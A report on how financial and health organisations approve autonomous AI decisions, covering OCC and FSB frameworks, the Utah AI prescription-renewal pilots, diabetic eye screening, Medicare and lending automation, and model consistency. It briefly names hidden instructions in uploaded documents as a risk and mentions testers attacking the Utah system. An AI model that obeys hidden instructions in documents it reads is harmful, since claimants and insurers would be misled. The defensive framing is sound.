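Finally, the committee attaches conditions and an expiry date, perhaps twelve months ahead. If nobody renews the approval, the model stops paying claims and they return to handlers. The claims department, which wants the system, therefore has to produce evidence for keeping it, and the risk team doesn't have to make the case for stopping it. Some events should bring the date forward, such as a new policy wording, a new country or a change of model. The OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with model updates, prompts or suppliers' modifications, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

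### Conditions that make approval likelier

No published study appears to have measured how much any single condition raises the chance of approval. The mechanisms below are inferences from the questions supervisors ask and the incentives of the people who sign off. Most conditions either limit the harm from a wrong decision or make it easier to learn how often decisions are wrong.

Test results are informative about future cases only if those cases resemble the tested ones, which is more likely when the scope is narrow. Claims for delayed bags under one policy wording closely resemble each other, whereas "all travel claims" includes a death abroad and an airport closed by volcanic ash. Narrowing the scope always gives up some of the benefit, so a proposer who starts narrow needs to show that the remainder is still worth having.

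Reversibility matters because a mistake that the organisation can undo does less harm than one it can't. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists reversibility and consequence among the factors that examiners may consider. Reviewers should ask whether anyone would actually reverse the decision, not just whether someone could. An insurer can reverse a mistaken refusal by paying later, but it will do so only if the claimant complains or an auditor finds the error, and by then the claimant may have borrowed to pay the hospital. It can often recover a mistaken payment from an honest customer, but usually not from a fraudster. Hospital staff can rebook a wrongly scheduled appointment but can't take back a dose of medicine.

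If the organisation can later check whether a decision was right, it can correct its estimate of the error rate instead of relying on the original test. Lenders can check against defaults. The insurer would need a substitute, such as having two experienced handlers judge a random sample of claims each week without seeing the model's decisions. If the handlers disagree with each other, the insurer learns that its policy wording is unclear, and it can't fix that by changing the model.

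A human baseline, meaning how well staff do the same job today, lets the committee compare the model with current practice instead of perfection. Suppose the model gets 3% of test claims wrong. If handlers get 6% of the same claims wrong, refusing the model means accepting more errors, whereas refusal is easy if they get only 1% wrong. Many organisations don't know their own figure, and it may surprise them. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe in *Noise* (2021) an exercise at an insurance company in which two claims adjusters valuing the same case typically differed by 43% of the average of their two figures. A baseline also protects the officer who approves the model, since she can later show how well staff did the job before. But even if the model has a lower overall error rate, its errors won't be acceptable if nearly all of them fall on claims written in Polish.

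In many cases the law requires an organisation to be able to give reasons to the person affected, and these reasons also help to find mistakes. If a claimant is told that her policy excludes unattended items and that she left her bag on the beach while she swam, she can reply that her sister was watching it. She would have nothing to correct if she were told only that her claim "does not meet our criteria". According to Legal 500, the OCC's method scores whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for its legal duties.

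If the head of claims signs as the named owner of the system's results, and the minutes record the risk officer's reservations, the risk officer won't bear the blame alone if the system fails. The owner needs the budget and authority to correct or stop the system. A committee makes a poor owner because each member may assume that someone else is monitoring the system.

The insurer also needs its supplier to give notice of model changes, because test results apply only to the version tested. National Law Review lists advance notice of material changes among the contract terms the OCC wants banks to consider. Thirty days' notice, with the old version still available, would give the insurer time to repeat its tests. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause, but it can partly protect itself by running the same set of claims through the model every week and checking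 whether the answers change.

A fallback makes the other conditions credible. If the only alternative to the model is a six-week backlog, managers will be reluctant to switch it off when something looks wrong. At 15 minutes each, 160 claims a day take 40 hours, the work of about five people. An insurer that dismisses its claims handlers after a successful launch therefore loses much of its ability to switch the model off. The fallback should also cover decisions already made. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, a Polsinelli article in the National Law Review, mentions procedures for reversing harmful actions and records good enough to reconstruct significant ones.

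### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board published the final, non-binding version of its practices on 15 October 2026. The Board described the June draft as a menu for all types of financial institution, to be applied in proportion to their size and use of AI. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the final text keeps the twelve practices. The right-hand column below applies them to the travel insurer.

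| Practice | What the insurer's reviewers might look for |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | A board decision on whether automatic refusals fit its risk appetite |
| 2. Governance and accountability | Written duties for claims, risk and audit |
| 3. AI risks in the risk management framework | An inventory entry and a place in the normal risk reports |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Changes to training and controls after incidents |
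| 5. Materiality and risk assessment | A rating before the project starts and after any major change |
| 6. Selection | A written reason for using a reasoning model instead of rules |
| 7. Data governance | Accurate claims files that the company may lawfully use |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | A reason that the claimant can understand and dispute |
| 9. Performance management | Tests before launch and monitoring afterwards |
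| 10. Human oversight | Handlers with the time and authority to intervene |
| 11. Cyber and ICT risk | Protection against instructions hidden in uploaded documents |
| 12. Third-party risk | A contract that covers model changes and loss of service |

The list is useful for finding what a proposal has left out, but it doesn't establish when a committee should approve one, because it sets no acceptable error rate or minimum test. The most noticeable revisions since June concern agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board now wants clear, risk-based triggers for human approval and has dropped the idea of treating AI as "synthetic employees" because agents do not reason like people.

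In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own governance with them. Skadden sells such work, but the advice is sensible because national authorities sit on the FSB and a compliance officer will want to see the questions before supervisors ask them.

### What American and British supervisors expect

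For fifteen years, American banks built their approval procedures around guidance on model risk that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The new guidance is the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 and the OCC's Bulletin 2026-13. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and suppliers' products. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism.

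The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of scope because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and they also exclude rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank used a language model to extract facts from documents and fixed rules to decide, the guidance might therefore not cover any part of the process, even though it would cover an old credit scorecard in the same department.

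Banks still have to govern these systems despite the exclusion. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a meeting on 1 May that she expected other risk management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that the old framework suited language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It also notes that Congress's audit office had concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule. A compliance officer might reasonably hesitate to assume that something called "guidance" can be ignored.

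The OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening, Reuters reported on 12 June in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, examiners were also asking what limits banks place on agents and whether the banks can audit an agent's decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

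In April the agencies also promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have issued it by late November 2026. The FDIC has published a separate request about how it examines banks' information technology (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, filled part of the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, the source of the four tiers. The bulletin refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the term the federal government now uses, and organises 16 topics under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners are to fit AI risks into existing categories, and a bank needs no separate AI risk appetite. Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC says it does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document, but the firm advises them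 to pay close attention to it anyway. Compliance officers will find it hard to ignore a list of examiners' questions.

Britain kept language models under its existing rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out its model risk principles in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it covers a system that produces "refuse, because the bag was unattended" more easily than the American definition does. The statement also expects each bank to make a specific senior manager responsible for its overall model risk framework. The principles apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital, so they don't cover the travel insurer or many smaller banks.

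British risk officers have a standard to apply when deciding whether to approve an autonomous AI system, but traditional validation fits these systems poorly. American risk officers have more freedom to design their own tests, but less assurance that an examiner will accept them.

### Survey evidence on why proposals fail

There is little public evidence on why risk and compliance officers reject particular proposals. Surveys usually cover what limits a firm's use of AI in general, and respondents may never have sat on an approval committee.

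In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms. The firms saw data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI. Among non-regulatory constraints, they ranked the safety, security and robustness of models first, followed by a shortage of skills. They were answering their own regulators, and both the models and the rules have changed since.

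PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of a trade news publisher, found that 30% of the financial firms surveyed named poor or fragmented data as the largest obstacle to further deployment. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports this figure without giving the number of respondents or their jobs, so the figure deserves little weight. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's finding that most firms struggle to measure the value of their AI is probably more relevant, because a committee that can't see the benefit has little reason to accept any risk.

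Michael Woodbridge, a cybersecurity partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton, told Reuters that firms often adopt AI faster than they can put controls in place, according to Khaleej Times. He may have a commercial interest in saying so because he advises companies on such controls, but his remark is consistent with the survey answers.

Poor data, fragile models and missing skills can each stall a proposal at a particular step of the approval process, but fear of blame may also play a part. A survey would struggle to detect that fear, because respondents would be more comfortable saying "our data are fragmented" than "I would be held responsible". An organisation can learn more by checking its own records for the step at which each proposal failed. If most failed at validation because nobody knew how to test them, it needs people who can. If the committee refused proposals that had passed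 every step, its members' incentives become a likelier explanation.

### Should some decisions never be delegated?

A board can avoid much of this work by prohibiting some autonomous decisions outright. One argument for prohibition applies however accurate the software is. When a court takes a child into care, or a hospital detains a psychiatric patient, the people affected are arguably owed a hearing by someone who can be moved by what they say and who takes responsibility for the decision.

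The argument applies less clearly to a lost suitcase. Most travellers presumably want the money more than a hearing, and a right of appeal to a person may give them whatever hearing they are owed. If a traveller is refused €300, the hearing can probably come after the decision, but an appeal comes too late when a decision takes effect at once and can't be undone.

Another argument for refusal is that some decisions are too rare to provide enough evidence. An insurer that handles six industrial fire claims a year, each worth more than €10 million, would wait decades for a useful record of how well a model decides them, and one mistake could cost more than the model ever saved. This is a strong reason to refuse today, though not quite a reason to refuse for ever, because past files from several insurers might one day provide enough cases to test the model.

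Prohibitions also protect committees from gradual pressure to extend a system's powers. A risk officer who has let a system approve claims up to €1,000 will find it awkward to object to €1,200. But it is hard to decide what to prohibit. Read literally, the Financial Stability Board's example of a ban on full automation in critical business areas would stop a bank from automatically blocking suspicious card payments, which no employee could do in time. Banning a type of technology works no better. The OCC observes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A ban based on how a decision affects people, such as a rule that no system may refuse medical cover on its own, is easier to justify and apply.

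Refusing automation also has costs, which rarely appear in a risk report. PYMNTS reports that the Financial Stability Board, in its final text, warns of "reduced competitiveness and diminished capacity to detect and manage cyber threats" at firms that don't adopt AI. But a company can adopt AI without letting it decide anything. For example, a model can detect fraud and leave the decision to an analyst. The warning supports autonomous decisions only where speed or volume makes human approval impractical, as when software has to isolate a computer during an attack. The insurer's 160 claims a day are far too few to make human approval impractical.

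The insurer's claimants would still benefit from faster payment. Suppose 30,000 of them, owed €400 on average, are paid a week sooner and would otherwise have carried the debt on a credit card at 20% a year. Each would save about €1.50, and together they would save roughly €46,000. In money alone, about 51 wrongly refused claims of €900 would cancel that out. The insurer may well save more than that on handlers' time. But both savings come mostly from claims that the model pays in full, so the cost of refusing automation is a fairly good argument for automatic payments and a weak one for automatic refusals.

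A refusal can also become outdated. The Financial Stability Board wants boards to check whether earlier decisions not to adopt AI still suit the firm's strategy. A committee can make that check easier by recording what evidence would change its mind. If its members can't name any, they probably object on principle. More testing won't resolve that objection, so they should put it to the board as a proposed prohibition.

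## Where has autonomous decision-making been approved, and on what terms?

Organisations already let software screen for eye disease, pay medical bills and grant loans without a person approving each case. Those systems use fixed rules, scoring models or image recognition. The best-documented attempt to give a language model similar authority is a Utah programme for renewing prescriptions. Seven months after its launch, doctors were still approving every renewal.

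### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, and the damage can cause blindness if nobody finds it in time. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and without a doctor looking at the photographs first, image-recognition software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or tells them to come back for screening in a year.

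The FDA relied on a trial that Abràmoff and colleagues reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. An independent reading centre in Wisconsin judged the same eyes from wider photographs and a retinal scan, so the software was measured against experts with better evidence.

The researchers set the targets in advance. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, had to exceed 85% and was 87.2%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be somewhat below the target. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears, had to exceed 82.5% and was 90.7%. The software could read the images of 96.1% of participants.

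Among the trial's participants, 23.8% had more than mild disease. In a group of 1,000 similar patients with readable images, the software would refer about 208 correctly and 71 unnecessarily. It would also tell about 30 people with more than mild disease to come back in a year. A specialist can correct an unnecessary referral within weeks, but nobody would check the 30 missed patients until their next screening.

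The FDA authorised the software only for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, and only with a particular camera. When the maker, Digital Diagnostics, wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two, it funded a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the FDA advised on the study's design and statistical tests.

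The maker also accepts contractual liability for the software's results in place of the clinicians who use it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. It makes sense for this product, because a family doctor who isn't able to read retinal photographs cannot check the result.

Much of the later evidence concerns whether patients get screened rather than whether the software is right. In the randomised ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues offered young people with diabetes either an AI examination during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed screening, as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also notes, compared with 22% of the referral group. Part of that gap comes from doing the test during the visit. The participants were aged 8 to 21, below the age range of the 2018 authorisation,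 so the result doesn't describe ordinary use under that authorisation.

The maker reports that over 1,000 clinics have the system, but independent figures suggest lighter use. In *NEJM AI* in 2023, Wu and colleagues reported about 15,000 American insurance claims for AI screening of diabetic eye disease up to the middle of that year. Many screenings may not have produced a claim, but 15,000 is small compared with the more than 30 million Americans who have diagnosed diabetes. The FDA's approval removed one obstacle, but clinics still had to buy a camera, train staff and get paid for the screening.

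### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has let a company called Doctronic test whether a conversational AI system can renew prescriptions, a task that normally needs a clinician even when a patient has taken the same blood pressure tablet for years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title includes the word "Draft". Its term was 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

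The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The agreement lists 192 medicines (news reports often say 190 or 191). They include vitamins and antihistamines but also antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

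A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It passes complex or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient or her pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point. But if the system can't match her identity or read the label, it offers her only an email address for technical support, so she is in effect refused without a clinician seeing her case.

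The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Accounts of these stages differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The signed text sets the limit at the first 250 patients in all, which would mean far less checking, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the same figure. The decisions would become autonomous only in the second stage.

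#### The evidence behind the approval

Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI and a clinician agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of cases, but on the leading diagnosis in only 81%. Both of the company's founders were among the study's authors, and treating a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. This evidence is weaker than the eye-screening trial's, but the requirement for doctors to review the early cases partly makes up for that.

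Utah could proceed without a trial because it waived its own rules. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state also promised not to discipline doctors merely for being named as the prescriber on renewals the AI authorises.

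The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the programme's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend it in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answered the worry about immediate harm, but not the complaint that the state had agreed to the later stages without consulting the board. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

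In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the system should have to see a patient's existing medical records. The agreement doesn't require this, so the AI depends largely on the prescription database and on what the patient remembers and chooses to disclose. Doctors who renew prescriptions often work with incomplete records too.

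#### Five months of results

The state published the first five months of results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. So out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven that a doctor was not yet ready to renew, and sent about nine to a doctor unnecessarily.

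The state's data sheet also gives a higher figure, 97%, for cases in which at least one of two doctors found renewal appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this figure could not be lower than the original 91%. A second review of the undisputed renewals might have found errors that the first doctor missed.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The lack of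 serious incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a doctor had approved every renewal.

Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, but the agreement doesn't require any. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for operating the system and leaves patients free to sue. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not yet settled whether the company would bear the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. She considers most of the medicines low-risk, but warns that one approval tends to lead quickly to broader ones.

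#### How Utah changed its terms

Utah has since given AI more to do and tightened some of its conditions. Doctronic's agreement lists the rate at which the AI and doctors agree as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a second company, Legion, to exceed 98% agreement over the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and 99% over the next 1,000 (at most nine). Doctronic's 91% would fall short of both thresholds if a doctor's request for more information counts as a disagreement.

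In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions for about 148 medicines, starting with the lower-risk ones. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the terms of this pilot add clearer liability provisions, better links to medical records and third-party evaluation, which address criticisms of the first pilot. Expect Fitness will use AI to plan pelvic floor exercises, and physical therapists will review the plans at first, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

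The third, Nolla Health, may write new prescriptions, unlike Doctronic, but only for eight acne treatments applied to the skin. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then spot-checks at least 10% a month. HealthDay reports that Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Within a year, Utah had gone from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it write new ones. Mello predicted this expansion, although the state has so far allowed it only for less dangerous medicines.

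### Paying claims automatically

Insurers are gradually replacing or supplementing their rule-based software with more sophisticated AI, at a pace that varies by country, according to the Financial Stability Board. The largest well-documented example of automated claims checking is traditional Medicare, the government-run counterpart of the Medicare Advantage plans, which receives more than a billion claims a year from doctors and hospitals. Its contractors' software checks each claim against coverage and billing rules, and staff examine the medical records behind fewer than 1% of claims.

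No single trial preceded this arrangement, but Medicare measures its performance each year. Reviewers take a random sample of claims, request the medical records and decide whether Medicare should have paid. The agency that runs Medicare estimated that 7.66% of spending, or $31.7 billion, was improper in the 2024 fiscal year. Most of that came from missing or inadequate documentation rather than proven fraud, and the estimate covers the whole payment system, not just the software. Still, few private insurers publish anything comparable.

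Those figures also show the limit of checking claims against rules. The software can check that a procedure fits a diagnosis code, but not whether the doctor performed it. The travel insurer would have the same problem with a well-forged hotel receipt. Medicare accepts some wrong payments so that it can pay claims quickly, and relies on later audits to recover part of the money and estimate the rest.

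Since 1996, Medicare's software has also refused some claims on its own because they contain certain combinations of billing codes that should not appear together, such as those for a complete procedure and one of its components. These refusals follow published rules, and the doctor or hospital can appeal. The software doesn't have to interpret an ambiguous clause or decide whether a patient is telling the truth.

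Private insurers' statements about automation need to be read with more caution. Lemonade, an American home and renters' insurer, said in its 2020 stock market prospectus that its software paid or declined about a third of claims without human intervention. After public criticism in 2021 over how it analysed claimants' videos, the company said it did not let AI reject claims. It may have been distinguishing AI from simple rules, such as one that declines a claim below the policy's excess. A risk committee should ask which kind of software refuses claims, because the two kinds fail in different ways.

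### Deciding loan applications automatically

Lenders automate refusals as well as approvals. Upstart, an American company, assesses personal loan applications for banks with a machine-learning model. The model, which is not a language model, takes fixed fields of data, including education and employment. In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, told Upstart in a "no-action letter" that its staff did not intend to recommend enforcement against the model under the law on credit discrimination.

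American credit law already allowed automation. The letter only reduced one legal risk, on the condition that Upstart report on its lending and compare its model's results with those of a more traditional model. In the comparison, which the Bureau published in 2019, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16% lower. Upstart did the analysis itself, so it is stronger evidence than an advertisement but weaker than an independent test.

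The Bureau renewed the letter in 2020. The approval covered the model as described, and in 2022 Upstart asked to end it early because it wanted to add many new variables without waiting for the regulator to review them. An organisation that rents a language model could face the same conflict each time its supplier releases an update.

Upstart has more recently said that around nine in ten of its loans require no human involvement from the company. This figure covers only loans that customers received, so it does not show how many refusals were automatic or how many were wrong. A committee considering automatic refusals would need both figures.

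### A trading model that had to wait

A Financial Stability Board case study describes a bank that postponed a new trading model because the model did not consistently outperform the existing one. The bank had a clear standard for comparison and could keep using the old model while it waited.

The word "consistently" makes this test hard to pass. Suppose a new model earns €3 million more than the old one in each of five months and €2 million less in each of the other seven. It earns €1 million more over the year but does worse in most months. If the bank can't explain why the new model did better in some months and worse in others, it has little reason to expect the same total next year.

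Utah's results show how often doctors agreed with the AI, but not how often two doctors would agree with each other about the same renewals. The second reviews suggest that doctors differ a good deal, since the second doctor usually sided with the AI. Without a rate of agreement between doctors, the AI's 91% agreement rate could mean that it is worse than a doctor or about as good.

### Which terms recur?

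| Decision | Technology | Main evidence at approval | Cases that go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer for diabetic eye disease or rescreen in a year | Image recognition | Trial with 900 people and targets set in advance | Positive results |
| Renew a prescription in Utah | Language model | Company study of a different task | All renewals at first; later, escalated cases and a sample |
| Pay a Medicare claim | Mostly fixed rules | No single trial; annual audits since | A small share before payment; a random sample afterwards |
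| Grant or refuse an Upstart loan | Machine-learning score | Company data, then a comparison reported to the regulator | Applications that need manual checks |

These cases are well documented but not a representative sample, and organisations have little reason to publicise proposals they turned down. Even so, under all four approvals, the task is narrowly defined and some cases go to a person. The eye-screening authorisation and Upstart's letter each covered a particular version of a system, so a major change needed further review. Doctronic and Upstart had to report to an outside body. The Utah pilots, which began with the least evidence, reduce human review in fixed stages.

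The approvals differ most in how they define success. The eye-screening researchers and Legion had numerical targets before the results came in. Doctronic did not, so officials have to decide after seeing the result whether 91% is good enough, while the company waits to expand. Liability terms also vary. One maker accepts liability by contract, while another agreement leaves it to the courts.

Organisations often automate favourable decisions before refusals, especially when the decision is about money or status. Since January 2025 the UK Home Office has automatically upgraded some EU citizens from temporary to permanent residence rights when government records show that they have lived in the country long enough. If the records don't show this, people keep their existing status, which the software can't take away, and can still apply for permanent rights.

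Lending and Medicare billing are exceptions because both allow automatic refusals. These refusals are based on structured data, come with a reason and leave the applicant or provider a next step. They offer little support for letting a language model refuse a claim on the grounds that the claimant's story is unconvincing.

In medicine, the answer a patient wants may be the dangerous one. An unnecessary referral takes up an afternoon, but a false all-clear can lead to a patient losing her sight. Renewing a prescription late or by mistake can also do harm, depending on the drug. A committee should therefore ask which wrong answer would do more damage and go unnoticed for longer, rather than assume that a "yes" is safe. For the travel insurer, the worse error is usually a wrong refusal.

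The insurer could copy Utah's stages but not its numbers, because at 160 claims a day it would get through the first 250 claims in under two working days and the next 1,000 in a little over six. It might be doing only spot checks before any refused claimant had complained or any forged receipt had been discovered. It would do better to make each stage last a minimum number of weeks as well as a number of claims, and to set the passing mark before the first claim arrives.

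## Do reasoning models decide the same case the same way twice?

A reasoning model can pay a claim on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday, even when nobody has changed the policy or the instructions. Public tests suggest that models have become much more accurate in two years but only slightly more consistent. People who do comparable work are also inconsistent, often more than their managers expect.

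### Why the answers vary

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model has written "this loss is" and gives "covered" a probability of 55% and "excluded" 45%. In 100 runs, it will write "excluded" about 45 times. A setting called temperature (T) changes these probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the probability of "covered" rises to about 60%, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero.

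The insurer may not be able to lower the temperature. Reasoning models don't let users set it, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from left to right, since it rounds each 0.4 away, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Suppliers process many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of addition. When two tokens are almost tied, other customers' traffic can therefore change which one the model writes.

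Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, but they took longer to produce. An insurer that rents a model can't make that change itself. The difference in wording was harmless here, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it decides a claim, and an early difference can change the rest of its reasoning.

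Other variation comes from outside the model. Two travellers who lose identical suitcases on the same flight will describe the loss in different words. An agent may check the policy before the flight details in one run and after them in another, or find that the flight database has timed out.

Suppliers also update their models. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the test contained only primes. The older version nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one nearly always "not prime", so the update had mostly reversed a default answer. An update that changed the default on unclear claims from "pay" to "refuse" would greatly affect travellers.

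### Measuring consistency

Outcome consistency is how consistently a system reaches the same result when the same case is run repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it from p, the share of runs in which the system gets a task right. The score for one task is (2p − 1)², and the system's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If one run out of five differs from the other four, the task scores 0.36.

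When the only options are to pay or refuse, the score also gives the chance that two runs agree. That chance is p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + (2p − 1)²)/2. A score of 0.64 therefore means two runs agree 82% of the time.

Another measure, pass^k, is the share of tasks that a system completes correctly in all of k attempts. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the share completed correctly at least once in k attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that works, but a claimant normally gets one decision.

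Two systems can both be right 90% of the time but differ in how consistently they decide the same claim. A predictable system gets the same 10% of claims wrong every time and the rest right. An erratic one has a 90% chance of being right each time it decides a claim, so its chance of getting a claim right five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

| | Predictable system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
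| Decisions that are right | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Wrong decisions on 40,000 claims | 4,000 | about 4,000 |
| Claims decided differently in a second run | 0 | about 7,200 |
| Wrong decisions if the majority of five runs counts | 10% | 0.9% |

The predictable system is better if the insurer can tell which tenth of claims it gets wrong. For example, if they all have handwritten receipts, a handler can take those claims and the system can safely decide the rest. If nobody can tell, the erratic system is easier to improve, because running each claim five times and taking a majority vote removes most of its errors but none of the predictable system's. Real systems fall between the two, and the vote will help less than the table suggests when one misunderstanding affects several runs.

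People can also exploit an erratic system by trying again. If it refuses a fraudulent claim nine times in ten, a fraudster who submits the claim five times has a 41% chance of getting paid at least once. To prevent this, the insurer would have to recognise resubmissions and send them to a person.

According to Rabanser and colleagues, better models will solve the problem only if they are close to perfect. A system with average accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.96 at 99% accuracy but only 0.36 at 80%, so a system that is right four times in five may be highly consistent or barely consistent.

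### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, which is closer to claims handling, an agent deals with simulated customers who want refunds or changes to bookings. The agent must follow the airline's policy, and it succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

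Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the supplier allowed it. The researchers then had another model rewrite each task in five ways that imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. In separate tests, they made tool calls fail with a probability of 20% and changed data formats, such as how a database writes dates.

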